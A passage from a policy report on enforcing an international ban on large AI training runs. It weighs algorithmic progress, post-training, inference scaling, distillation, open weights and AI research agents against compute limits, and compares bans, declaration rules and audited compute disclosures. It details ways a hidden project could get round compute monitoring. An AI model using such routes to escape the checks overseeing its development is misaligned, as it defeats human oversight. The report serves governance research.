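Governments could lower the limit every year to keep pace. If they cut it 3-fold a year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would reach 10²², the level below which MIRI would leave runs unmonitored, in 4.2 years. Each cut would bring more universities and small companies under the rules and more ordinary buildings under suspicion. The detection floor would fall with the limit only if inspectors got better at finding small sites. Barnett thinks that governing AI through computing would probably become infeasible if a single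 consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

### Would progress continue at this pace under a ban?

All of these rates come from years in which developers could train ever larger models. If finding better algorithms depends on larger runs, a ban would slow the algorithmic progress that wears it down.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the most direct evidence that an algorithm's advantage can grow with the size of the run. It compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's essay, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times. Two changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns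 from, account for 88 percent of the estimated progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. In the same period, developers of notable models increased their computing about fourfold a year. Much of the progress that seemed to come from many new ideas may have come from a few ideas that helped more as runs grew.

If that is right, a ban could last much longer than the table suggests. The study's results imply a gain of about 2.2-fold a year. If the two big changes were one-time events and only the other 12 percent continued, the gain would be about 1.1-fold a year, and a hundredfold improvement would take almost 50 years. This is an extreme case, because nobody can rule out another invention as important as the Transformer. The biggest experimental run also used only about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result at 10²³ is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude, and the experiments did not cover post-training.

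The calculations above assume that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale. Ho and colleagues made the same assumption and warned that the rate might be faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. If so, a hidden project limited to small training runs would gain less from new algorithms than the estimates for leading models imply.

Researchers may also need large runs to learn which ideas work. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Training a model to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time on a system as small as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

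There is also evidence that progress can continue without larger training runs. Ho observes that models improved over the year before his essay although training computing grew little, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Companies can improve data without a large cluster by hiring people to write and check it. Ho concludes that data and scale both matter, and that neither fully accounts for the measured gains.

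A training limit would also still allow many experiments. The Transformer's growing advantage was already visible in runs of less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 can do in 17 minutes. That is a million times below the level at which MIRI would ban training and 10,000 times below the level at which it would start monitoring. Researchers could find the next such idea legally, and an offender could then use it in a large secret run. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would probably slow progress very little, because almost every experiment developers have ever run would stay legal.

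The pace of algorithmic progress depends on the number of researchers as well as on computing. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of all the research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown about 2.3-fold a year, so total research has doubled in less than a year. If staff numbers stopped growing, the next doubling would take about 14 months, the one after it 28 months and the third 56. After five years, efficiency would have improved about 6-fold, compared with 100-fold if staff numbers had kept growing. This calculation assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work. If they do, the slowdown would be smaller. A ban that made AI a less attractive career could therefore slow the weakening of its computing limit without forbidding any research.

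The calculation leaves out research by AI systems. Tadepalli models this possibility, holding computing and the number of human researchers fixed, as they might be under a strict treaty. In 49 percent of simulations, AI systems both became more efficient and took over human research tasks fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. Tadepalli warns that this share is not a probability. The model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments and for training new models, and Ho expects that need to slow progress considerably. MIRI's treaty would restrict such training but let owners keep running existing models, so its inspectors would have to watch for AI systems doing forbidden research at monitored sites.

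### MIRI's case for restricting research

MIRI does not expect a training limit to hold without a ban on some research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes three ways continued research would undermine the treaty. Steady improvement in algorithms, which the paper puts at 3-fold a year, would eventually make dangerous AI possible on consumer computers, which MIRI does not want governments to monitor. Sudden advances would give less notice. The paper cites an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Researchers might also find a very different way to build AI that needs far less computing.

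The first of these arguments assumes slower progress than MIRI's own later work suggests. The paper says that at 3-fold a year, there would be plenty of signs that the treaty was becoming unstable. At Scher's best guess of 20-fold, a ban set 100 times below the danger level would fail in about 18 months, leaving governments little time to notice the problem and renegotiate. Faster progress strengthens the case for restricting research, but the restrictions also have to work almost from the start.

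MIRI thinks interviews and whistleblower protections could enforce the restrictions because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can do this research. Inspectors could also find evidence of forbidden research if developers used unapproved methods in permitted training runs. Barnett adds that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret program without anyone noticing.

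Barnett also describes how the restrictions could fail. Researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. Governments that keep inspectors out of military data centers would probably keep them out of classified research too, and a government would struggle to prove it had no secret program. If AI systems could do the research, rules aimed at people would matter much less. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government that refuses inspections can later change its mind.

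The scope of the ban is another problem. MIRI hopes to restrict only research that makes AI more capable in general, but accepts that the ban might have to be fairly broad within AI. A method that makes a customer-service model cheaper to train could do the same for a dangerous one. If Ho is right about data, the ban would also have to reach the companies that produce it. The training-data firm Surge AI alone had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, and many of its staff may not consider themselves AI researchers.

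Little evidence exists on how much such a ban would achieve. Koopmanschap and Barten name algorithmic progress as one of two trends that push the necessary limit down, but they leave the effect of research bans to future work. As a rough estimate, if restrictions halved the pace of algorithmic progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, every time in the table would double, and a ban that would have lasted 4.2 years would last 8.4. MIRI wants a halt that could continue for decades, so if algorithms improve 3-fold a year, the restrictions would have to stop most of that progress. A government that wanted only a few years to prepare could manage with much weaker restrictions, or perhaps none if it set the training limit low enough.

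Barnett's paper takes a stricter view, arguing that some limits on research would probably be necessary to restrain AI for "more than a few months". That fits if algorithms improve at the fastest estimated rates, or if the training limit is set close to the danger level. At the slower rates, a limit with a wide safety margin could last several years.

### Cheaper chips

Chips also improve, though more slowly than algorithms. Tadepalli uses a figure of about 1.3-fold a year for the gain in computing per dollar. At that rate, the cost of a given run halves in about 2.6 years and falls tenfold in nearly nine years. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $700 million at the price Heim and Koessler estimated, and about $70 million nine years later if algorithms did not improve.

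With algorithms improving 3-fold a year and chips getting cheaper, the cost of reaching a fixed ability falls about 3.9-fold a year. It drops tenfold in 20 months, compared with 25 months from algorithms alone. Cheaper chips therefore bring the tenfold drop forward by only about five months, but they also affect who can afford to break the rules.

Chips that do more work per dollar also undermine a treaty, because they let more people afford a run that reaches the limit. They leave the number of FLOP in a run unchanged, so they cannot bring a dangerous run under a limit measured in FLOP.

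Governments can control access to better chips more easily than access to better algorithms. Hidden chips do not improve, so an offender must obtain newer ones to benefit from better hardware. If inspectors track every chip from the factory to a monitored site, they can see where the newer ones go. But algorithms do not have to be manufactured, and anyone who reads about a new one can use it.

### Do the largest developers stay ahead?

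Pilz, Heim and Brown take a more reassuring view of falling costs. Better algorithms help every developer, including those with the most computing. If efficiency triples, a small laboratory can train last year's best model, but a company with 100 times as much computing can use the same methods to train a better one. The large company therefore reaches each new ability first, and can discover the dangers, warn others and help build defenses before the ability becomes cheap.

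The evidence about scale supports this argument. If new algorithms help large runs more than small ones, as the Transformer did, the largest developers gain more from each advance and their lead may grow. The argument also fits a treaty that lets AI keep improving under supervision, like the AI Futures Project's plan, because better algorithms would do little to help a secret project catch up with legal developers.

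A ban on reaching a certain level of ability removes most of this reassurance. The largest developers would have to stop at the same limit as everyone else, so their extra chips would not keep them ahead. A hidden project would only have to reach the forbidden level once, without needing to overtake anyone, and every improvement in algorithms would bring that level closer.

Even without a ban, a lead helps only if the leader can use it to protect others. A company that finds a flaw in widely used software can fix it before weaker models learn to exploit it. MIRI doubts that defense would keep up everywhere, and names biological weapons as a possible case where attacks are cheap and protection is extremely difficult. If so, the largest developer's two-year lead matters little, because the danger begins when someone willing to use the same ability can afford it.

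## Can dangerous abilities be reached without the banned step?

A ban on large training runs gives warning only if the offender needs a large training run. The margins calculated earlier depend on this, because in those calculations harm became possible when a single run passed some number of FLOP. But a developer may also be able to gain dangerous abilities by training a model further after the first run, using more computing per task, training a small model on the output of a stronger one, or starting from an existing model. If any of these is enough to make the harm possible, other governments get as little warning as they did in the invented treaty when one member already had a trained model.

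All of these methods run on AI chips, so a cap on how many chips can be held together covers more of them than a limit on training does. The cap still leaves gaps, and the largest are for models that already exist.

### Training after the first training

Much recent progress in post-training comes from reinforcement learning, or RL. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

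Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), new reinforcement learning techniques then made tripling post-training computing at least as useful as tripling pre-training computing, and it cost very little because post-training was so small. Epoch AI estimates that a developer could now match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training computing. In its example, a budget of $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training shrinks to $20 million and $2 million. The estimate is rough because it rests on limited data and varies with the test.

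OpenAI probably used less computing power to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the company applied new training techniques to a smaller model because it lacked the time, data and experiments to do so at GPT-4.5's size, while Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. GPT-5 still did better than GPT-4.5 on many tasks. A ban with a computing threshold just below GPT-4.5's total might therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.

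This gap may be closing. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford estimates from OpenAI's charts that a developer needs 10,000 times as much RL computing to get the gain that 100 times as much inference would bring. RL could grow at first without adding much to total training computing because it started so small. In Ord's example, RL added 1 percent to the training computing of OpenAI's o1 and 10 percent to that of its successor, o3, so a tenfold increase in RL raised the total by only 9 percent. But xAI's Grok 4 used about as much computing for RL as for pre-training, so another tenfold increase from there would raise the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much. An ordinary limit on total FLOP would catch post-training on that scale.

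In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI treats the figure of 10,000 with caution. OpenAI's charts have few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and RL methods have probably improved since. Developers have also kept increasing the computing they use for RL. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) attributed major recent gains to more RL computing. According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the agency Digital Applied, the coding company Cursor disclosed that it used more computing on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than on pre-training the underlying model.

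MIRI addresses this with a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. Grok 4's post-training took about 10²⁶, a thousand times more, so the limit would stop the largest RL runs, but it might not stop smaller ones that matter. Ord estimates that pre-training models like o3 takes about 10²⁵ FLOP and that o1's RL used 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, which would be about 10²³. The limit would therefore permit roughly the amount of RL that produced o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a particular task, typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

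A cap on chips gives more protection here than the earlier estimate of ten weeks for 16 H100s suggested, because RL uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that RL achieves only 5 to 20 percent of a chip's peak 16-bit speed. At that rate, the same 16 chips would need one to four years.

Inspectors would struggle to measure post-training at a large site because RL consists largely of running the model on practice problems, which resembles serving customers. The limit in MIRI's draft on the If Anyone Builds It website applies to each post-training run separately, so inspectors would also need a rule for adding up successive runs on one model. The EU avoids this problem in principle by counting cumulative computing. MIRI's draft lets the treaty's technical staff change the numbers, so they could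 lower the limit as RL improves.

### More computing at the time of use

A developer can get better results from a finished model without further training, by having it reason at length before answering or make many attempts from which a program picks the best. Lyptus Research rated models on hacking tasks by the length of the tasks they could complete, measured in human working time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's rating rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers let it use ten million tokens (pieces of words) instead of two million.

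Ord argued that if extra inference can lift a model below a training limit to the level of one above it, the limit no longer separates the dangerous models from the rest. In February 2025, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, he wrote that this could "derail" governance by training thresholds. By October, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, he argued only that it complicates them. His example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. But he noted that extra inference often stops helping after a point, and that models with more training benefit from it too, so he would keep the thresholds.

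Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested the argument on published benchmark results during a MIRI fellowship. The smaller model needed about 25 times as much inference to match a model trained with ten times as much computing. The token counts in the post, 111,300 for the larger model and 1.6 million for the smaller, imply a factor closer to 14. Both figures are within an earlier estimate of 10 to 100.

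If replacing each tenfold step in training takes 25 times as much inference, replacing the three steps from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 16,000 times as much, which is close to Ord's figure. The disagreement is about whether inference can keep replacing training over that whole range. In Ruiloba Portilla's data it does not. Scores levelled off at some number of tokens in every period, and models with more training scored higher at any given amount of inference. But the data are sparse, most training totals are estimates, and the analysis leaves out making many attempts and keeping the best. The amount of inference that models can use before their scores level off has also generally grown.

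A limit on training compute still restrains what inference can do, but it needs a safety margin. If a regulator thinks danger begins at 10²⁵ FLOP with ordinary use, a ban starting at that number is set too high, because a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run for longer might be as capable.

Heavy inference also limits how widely an offender can use the result. If each task takes 100 times as much computing, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks. That is a serious obstacle to harms that need thousands of copies of the model working at once, but not to harms that need only one good answer.

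A cap on the number of chips in each cluster covers only part of this gap. Copies of a model can work on separate tasks without fast connections between them, so inference, unlike training, does not need one large site. Ord expects this to make monitoring the largest data centers less useful. The slow connections that Scher and Thiergart suggest for monitored sites would not help either, because they are meant to allow inference while blocking training. A record of where every chip is would cover more of the gap than a cap on each cluster.

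A cap fixed in H100-equivalents would allow more inference every year. H100-equivalents count 8-bit operations, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing grew 2.6-fold.

Ord describes a possible fix in which regulators set a second, lower threshold for models that developers have post-trained to use a lot of inference. They might set it at 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, and keep 10²⁶ for other models. He warns that this would blur the clear line that makes thresholds workable. Regulators could also test models with a large inference budget, which the EU's code of practice already asks developers to take into account.

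Others would regulate inference itself. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting it and judged that fifteen already have some supporting commercial technology. None was adequate against a capable state running its own models, the most worrying potential violator of a treaty. Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion, since monitoring a model's use works only if inspectors know of every copy.

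Computing is also harder to count for inference than for training. A training run ends with a total that a regulator can compare with a limit. The computing used for inference depends on the user, can differ a thousandfold between tasks, and takes place after the regulator has decided whether to allow the model.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation lets a small model acquire abilities from a stronger one, and the small model's own training run may fall well below a training limit. A training ban therefore does little to prevent this once the strong model exists. A cap on chips slows the small model's training, but the delay shrinks with the model's size.

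Distillation has limits. Epoch AI observes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Models below a certain size probably also cannot have strong general abilities, however capable the model they were distilled from.

One variant might not need a stronger teacher. A developer uses extra inference to improve a model's answers, trains a new model to give those answers directly, and repeats the process. DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero this way. The program searched many moves ahead while playing itself and learned to predict the moves the search chose, which made the next search stronger. After 40 days its rating was 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, its rating was 3,055.

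Go has clear rules and a definite winner, and Ord thinks it is "not at all clear" that the process would work for language models. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for it are improving, because the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of ability falls about 73-fold a year, by the median estimate. No one can tell from public data whether any company has made the process work. A training limit would cover it if the limit counted all the rounds together, including their inference.

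A broader fix is to count all the computing that goes into a model. Epoch AI asked whether a small model's total should include the computing used to train the larger model that wrote its training data. The table shows how much the answer matters for a hypothetical model under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP.

| What the rule counts | Running total (FLOP) | Over the limit? | What inspectors would need |
|---|---|---|---|
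| Pre-training | 8 × 10²³ | No | The developer's logs |
| Plus post-training | 8.9 × 10²³ | No | A way to tell RL from customer service |
| Plus running a larger model to write training data | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Records from whoever ran the larger model |
| Plus experiments | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes | A rule for which experiments belong to which model |
| Plus training the larger model | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | Yes | A total that its owner may keep secret |

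Measurement fails in the lower rows. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a minority of developers' research computing. One experiment may also help a dozen later models. The last row would make the ban far too broad as well. A hospital that trained a small model on a public chatbot's answers would have to count the chatbot's entire total as its own and would break the law. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models, usually without a label, so a developer might not know which larger models had contributed to its data.

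A workable rule probably extends no further than the third row, and covers that row only when the developer itself ran the larger model. Beyond that, preventing the larger model from being built is more practical than tracing what smaller models learned from it.

### Models that already exist

A ban on future training would not stop people from using a model whose weights are already public. Anyone with enough chips can run it, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the misuse risk from releasing a dangerous model's weights as "persistent and irreversible."

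The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones, which their developers keep on their own servers. AISI found that open models trailed by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the hacking gap at six to seven months. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the gap has averaged four months since January 2026.

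AISI treats the gap as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools. Governments have roughly the same time to act. If a closed model showed a dangerous ability in March, an open model might match it between July and October. A training ban that took effect before the open model caught up could still prevent that, provided the open developers needed a banned run to catch up. After October, a ban would be too late for that ability but could still stop the next one.

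How much harm follows from an open release is less certain. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. But Epoch polled American adults in June and September and found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. Such polls would miss attacks on companies or governments, and these were only three months apart.

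Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to respond to the July intrusion. A critic in the article replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot.

A cap on chips limits how many copies of an open model one owner can run, and MIRI's post-training limit restricts how much anyone can improve it. Neither limit covers the smallest models. Some open models run on a personal computer, and according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, abilities that appear in the leading models are likely to be widely available within a year. Safeguards inside a model offer little protection because, Ansari concludes, fine-tuning removes them. Controls on a company's own platform can survive fine-tuning, but people can run an open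 model without that platform.

Only a rule that applies before publication could close this gap. The White House's voluntary review of leading models for hacking risk reportedly doesn't cover open models so far. Inspectors could easily see whether a developer had published a model's weights, but nobody can count the copies once they are published.

Closed models are easier to contain. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data center and monitoring that site closely. Heavy inference also makes stolen weights somewhat less valuable, since a thief still has to pay for the computing to run them. But a ban on training would leave a dangerous model in the hands of a government that legally owns it.

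### AI systems that do AI research

A developer could also use existing models to find better training methods, which would let it build a dangerous model with less computing power. This requires no banned run and no new chips, because chips that now serve customers could run research agents instead.

The companies' own measurements suggest that AI already does a large share of the routine work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day its research staff worked. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the staff's. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day at public prices, and Epoch AI finds that this spending has recently doubled about every month. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that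 would take a skilled researcher a few days.

These figures measure activity more than progress. An agent's working day may produce less than a person's, and OpenAI cautions that overall research will probably not speed up as fast as the figures rise. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers ran more experiments than ever, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than a year earlier.

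Anthropic similarly says that Claude writes 80 percent of its code and that human review has become the main constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If coding took half of all research time and became ten times as fast, research as a whole would take 55 percent as long as before, making it only 1.8 times as fast. The other half of the work would limit the speed of research until AI could do that too.

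Both companies are describing their own products, and outside evidence is scarce. In a November 2025 article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that the debate over AI speeding up its own development rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and they called for experiments.

OpenAI's data also show that chips freed by restricting one use can move to others. In August 2026 the company confined its Astra model to more secure research systems. Over the next week, the chips allocated to RL work on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but about 85 percent of the freed chips went to other models. This was one company over one week, and its restrictions were never meant to reduce total computing. Still, if a treaty banned large training runs but left the chips running, a similar shift would probably follow, and some of the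 freed chips could go to research agents.

A training limit does not cover such research. A cap on chips restricts it at unmonitored sites by limiting how many agents a hidden project can run. At monitored sites, only MIRI's ban on research would apply. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track and publish their progress toward AI that improves itself. This would give governments some numbers, but the easiest things to count, such as lines of code and hours of agent work, are poor measures of how fast research is moving. An inspector reading an agent's logs would also have to judge whether a program that makes a model cheaper to run is ordinary maintenance, forbidden research, or both.

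## Is it better to ban the early step or only to monitor it?

Most of the work that an early ban would stop is harmless, and some ways of reaching a dangerous ability avoid the banned step. Governments could therefore let companies keep their chips and train large models, as long as they do neither in secret.

### Three ways to write the rule

A flat ban forbids large clusters, large training runs or both, whatever their purpose. A declaration rule allows them but requires the owner to announce them and accept monitoring, so the offence is failing to declare one. A disclosure rule sets no limit but requires companies to publish how they use their chips, and the only offence is a false report.

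Against a secret project, a declaration rule that covers clusters gives as much warning as a ban on them. A hidden site breaks both rules from the day its owner sets it up, and inspectors look for the same signs. They don't have to prove what the chips are for, just as an unauthorized plant would have been a violation in itself under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Declarations might even make the search easier. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidate sites, a site that one check flagged had just under a 2 percent chance of being the breach. If lawful owners had declared 800 of those sites, inspectors could drop them from the search, and a flagged site's chance of being the breach would rise to about 8 percent.

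A declaration rule also restricts lawful work much less than a flat ban, which would prevent every new model above the limit. Under a declaration rule, developers could still train these models if they filed paperwork and accepted monitors.

Monitoring alone leaves less time to stop an open dash, because declared chips stay in place. In the earlier estimates, the owner of 100,000 declared chips could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP 16 days before other governments could respond. If a ban had removed all large clusters, the same owner would first have to buy chips and convert a building. By the earlier estimates, that would take 210 days and the run on 10,000 chips another 12, while detection and response would take 17, so other governments could respond 205 days before the run finished.

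The table assumes that danger begins at 10²⁵ FLOP and that the hidden cluster has 10,000 chips, which the offender bought after the rule began.

| Rule | Offence | Lawful large runs | Margin against the hidden cluster (days) | Margin against an open dash (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on large clusters | Having the cluster | None | 28 | 205 |
| Ban on large runs, chips stay | Starting the run | None | −182 | −16 |
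| Declaration of clusters and runs | Leaving either undeclared | All, with monitors | 28 | −16 |
| Disclosure only | A false report | All | Depends on auditors finding it | None, since the run is legal |

On these numbers, a training ban that leaves the chips in place does worse than a declaration rule and stops more lawful work. Only a ban that removes the chips gives extra time, and none of the four proposals would scrap them. MIRI's treaty combines a flat ban on large training runs with something close to a declaration rule for chips, which owners may keep at monitored sites.

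A declared run can still produce a dangerous model, and a declaration rule gives other governments notice but gives nobody the right to stop the run. If the rule required 30 days' notice, an honest developer with 100,000 chips would give them 31 days' warning of a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. They could use the time to strengthen their defenses or pressure the developer, but also to start a run of their own.

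### A treaty that only forbids surprise

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a declaration rule between the United States and China. Any training run above a set amount of computing would be illegal unless it was declared in advance and monitors could follow it. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled technical office would receive narrow extracts from these records, compare them with counts of chips, and ask to visit a site if the evidence looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and its consequences. A similar agreement might have shortened the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

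Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, calls an agreement to warn each other a weaker bargain than a cap on what AI can do. Both countries could keep building what they like and would give up only the ability to surprise each other. He thinks both might want this if they expect development to continue, doubt that a small lead would last, and would lose more from an emergency effort to catch up than they gain from secrecy. He assumes these conditions for the sake of argument and does not claim they hold.

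The treaty also depends on monitors finding a forbidden run quickly. If they find it only after the developer has trained and copied the model, Daley writes, they have "information, not a warning". For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 100,000 chips, the records would have to reach the monitors within hours.

### The access that proves compliance also exposes secrets

A declaration rule allows much of the activity that a ban would stop, but it requires giving up some secrecy. In a passage quoted by Lamberth and Scharre (2023), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute the rarity of arms control to this trade-off. A government will accept limits only if it can check that its rival is keeping them. That requires access to the rival's facilities, which may also reveal weaknesses that the government could exploit in an arms race or a war. If one side needs more access than the other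 can safely give, they won't reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with the limits.

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Daley illustrates this with Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos and biological weapons. Silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so satellites can count them without anyone going inside. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who goes in to find out will see commercial processes unrelated to weapons.

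AI data centers fall between these cases. They are large and draw a lot of power, but one cluster may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the military. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what program they are running. The answers would also show how quickly the country could concentrate its computing power in a crisis, where its bottlenecks are, and how its best laboratory trains a model.

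*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that better instruments, which let inspectors learn more from outside, don't always make agreements easier, because information collected for monitoring can also give a military advantage. Daley thinks AI makes this problem worse. Software that can find a forbidden run in routine records can also reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments and how often its chips fail. Since a rival can store the records and analyze them years later with better tools, a cautious government has to assume the worst about what they will reveal.

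Daley bases his main claim on this: improving one part of verification can make another part worse. A government that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use this doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. A more powerful monitoring system can therefore make a deal harder to reach.

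AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues, more hopefully, that inspectors working beside the staff of laboratories and data centers could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. That may well be true, but this kind of inspection would also reveal the most about the work being inspected. Governments could verify a slowdown if they accepted that exposure, but Coe and Vaynman argue that they often won't.

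### Three inspections or seven

Before the 1963 test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many on-site inspections to allow for underground tests. Only a visit could settle whether some tremors were tests or earthquakes. According to Daley, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each visit would give the Americans some assurance and also a chance to spy.

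Neither number came from a seismologist. Suppose, with invented figures, that instruments recorded 50 unexplained tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three visits would have a 28 percent chance of reaching at least one test, and seven visits a 55 percent chance. An expert can calculate these odds, but whether 28 percent is enough depends on how much a government fears a secret test and how much its rival fears the inspectors. The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

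Technical doubts gave opponents of a full ban on nuclear tests more arguments. A country can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large enough underground cavity, but how well this would work in practice depended on the geology, the construction and what other traces the test left. Opponents emphasized the assumptions that most favored a cheat, while supporters emphasized the difficulty of the work and the risk of exposure. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of these debates, expects the same argument over computing limits. An honest critic could raise almost every gap this report has described, from small hidden sites to better algorithms, and so could someone who wants no agreement at all.

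Daley suggests two ways to slow the cycle. Designers should keep the evidence of compliance separate from everything else, and let the inspected country check what the inspectors collected and kept. Both sides should also work together to test methods of cheating, under conditions agreed in advance, so that opponents find it harder to invent new doubts each time a deal is close. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It developed and tested ideas that later went into the verification system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. That work took two decades, which Daley thinks is too long for AI.

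Some joint work has begun outside government. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, American, Chinese and other scholars discuss checking AI commitments through oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They say the methods vary in maturity and need further research and testing. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight, and that agreements with independent verification have been in decline for 30 years.

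### Publishing how companies use their chips

Two proposals from November 2026 would start with disclosure inside companies. Both aim at "pacing", or delaying the date at which AI reaches a given level of ability. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much of their computing goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, and describes his confidence in the argument as medium.

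He argues that nearly every measure short of switching off the chips depends on such reports. For example, a company that must wait some months before its own staff use a new model could break that rule by running the model on chips that the auditor never sees. So even though the rule doesn't mention chips, auditors must confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that there are no others.

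Lifland also argues against relying on a training ban alone. If researchers keep improving their methods while large runs are illegal, the unused improvements build up into what he calls a "software overhang". AI ability could then jump suddenly once someone allows a large run again, and in the meantime a rival could steal the new methods. MIRI would prevent this by forbidding the research. Lifland would rather limit researchers' computing power, which slows them without anyone having to decide which ideas are illegal.

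Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how the reports would work. Each company would keep a database of every job its chips do, with the chip-hours, chip type and time. For a research job, the database would also record the owner, code and data. For a customer's request, it would record the account, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the company later trains on the result. Auditors could read the text of the exchange unless the company has agreed to keep none of that customer's data. Each research job would link to the agent that started it and to any jobs or agents it started, so auditors could trace work that no person had launched directly.

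The company would then count all its chips in a common unit and sort the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand. Any work that makes models more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company under no restrictions, 64 percent of computing goes to capabilities research. Another 2 percent serves customers but feeds back into training, bringing the total to 66 percent. Serving other customers takes 19 percent, and the other 15 percent goes to screening for misuse, research that doesn't add ability, and idle chips. With pacing, capabilities research falls to 20 percent and 51 percent goes to customers, so the company could earn more from the models it already has.

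A report might come out every two weeks with the auditor's unresolved questions, an estimated error rate, and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects not classified as capabilities research, drawn at random with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10 percent of the computing used by such projects were disguised capabilities work, a sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including some of it. At 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent for one report and close to certainty over a year, though a reader would still have to recognize the disguise. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry real liability, as false financial statements do.

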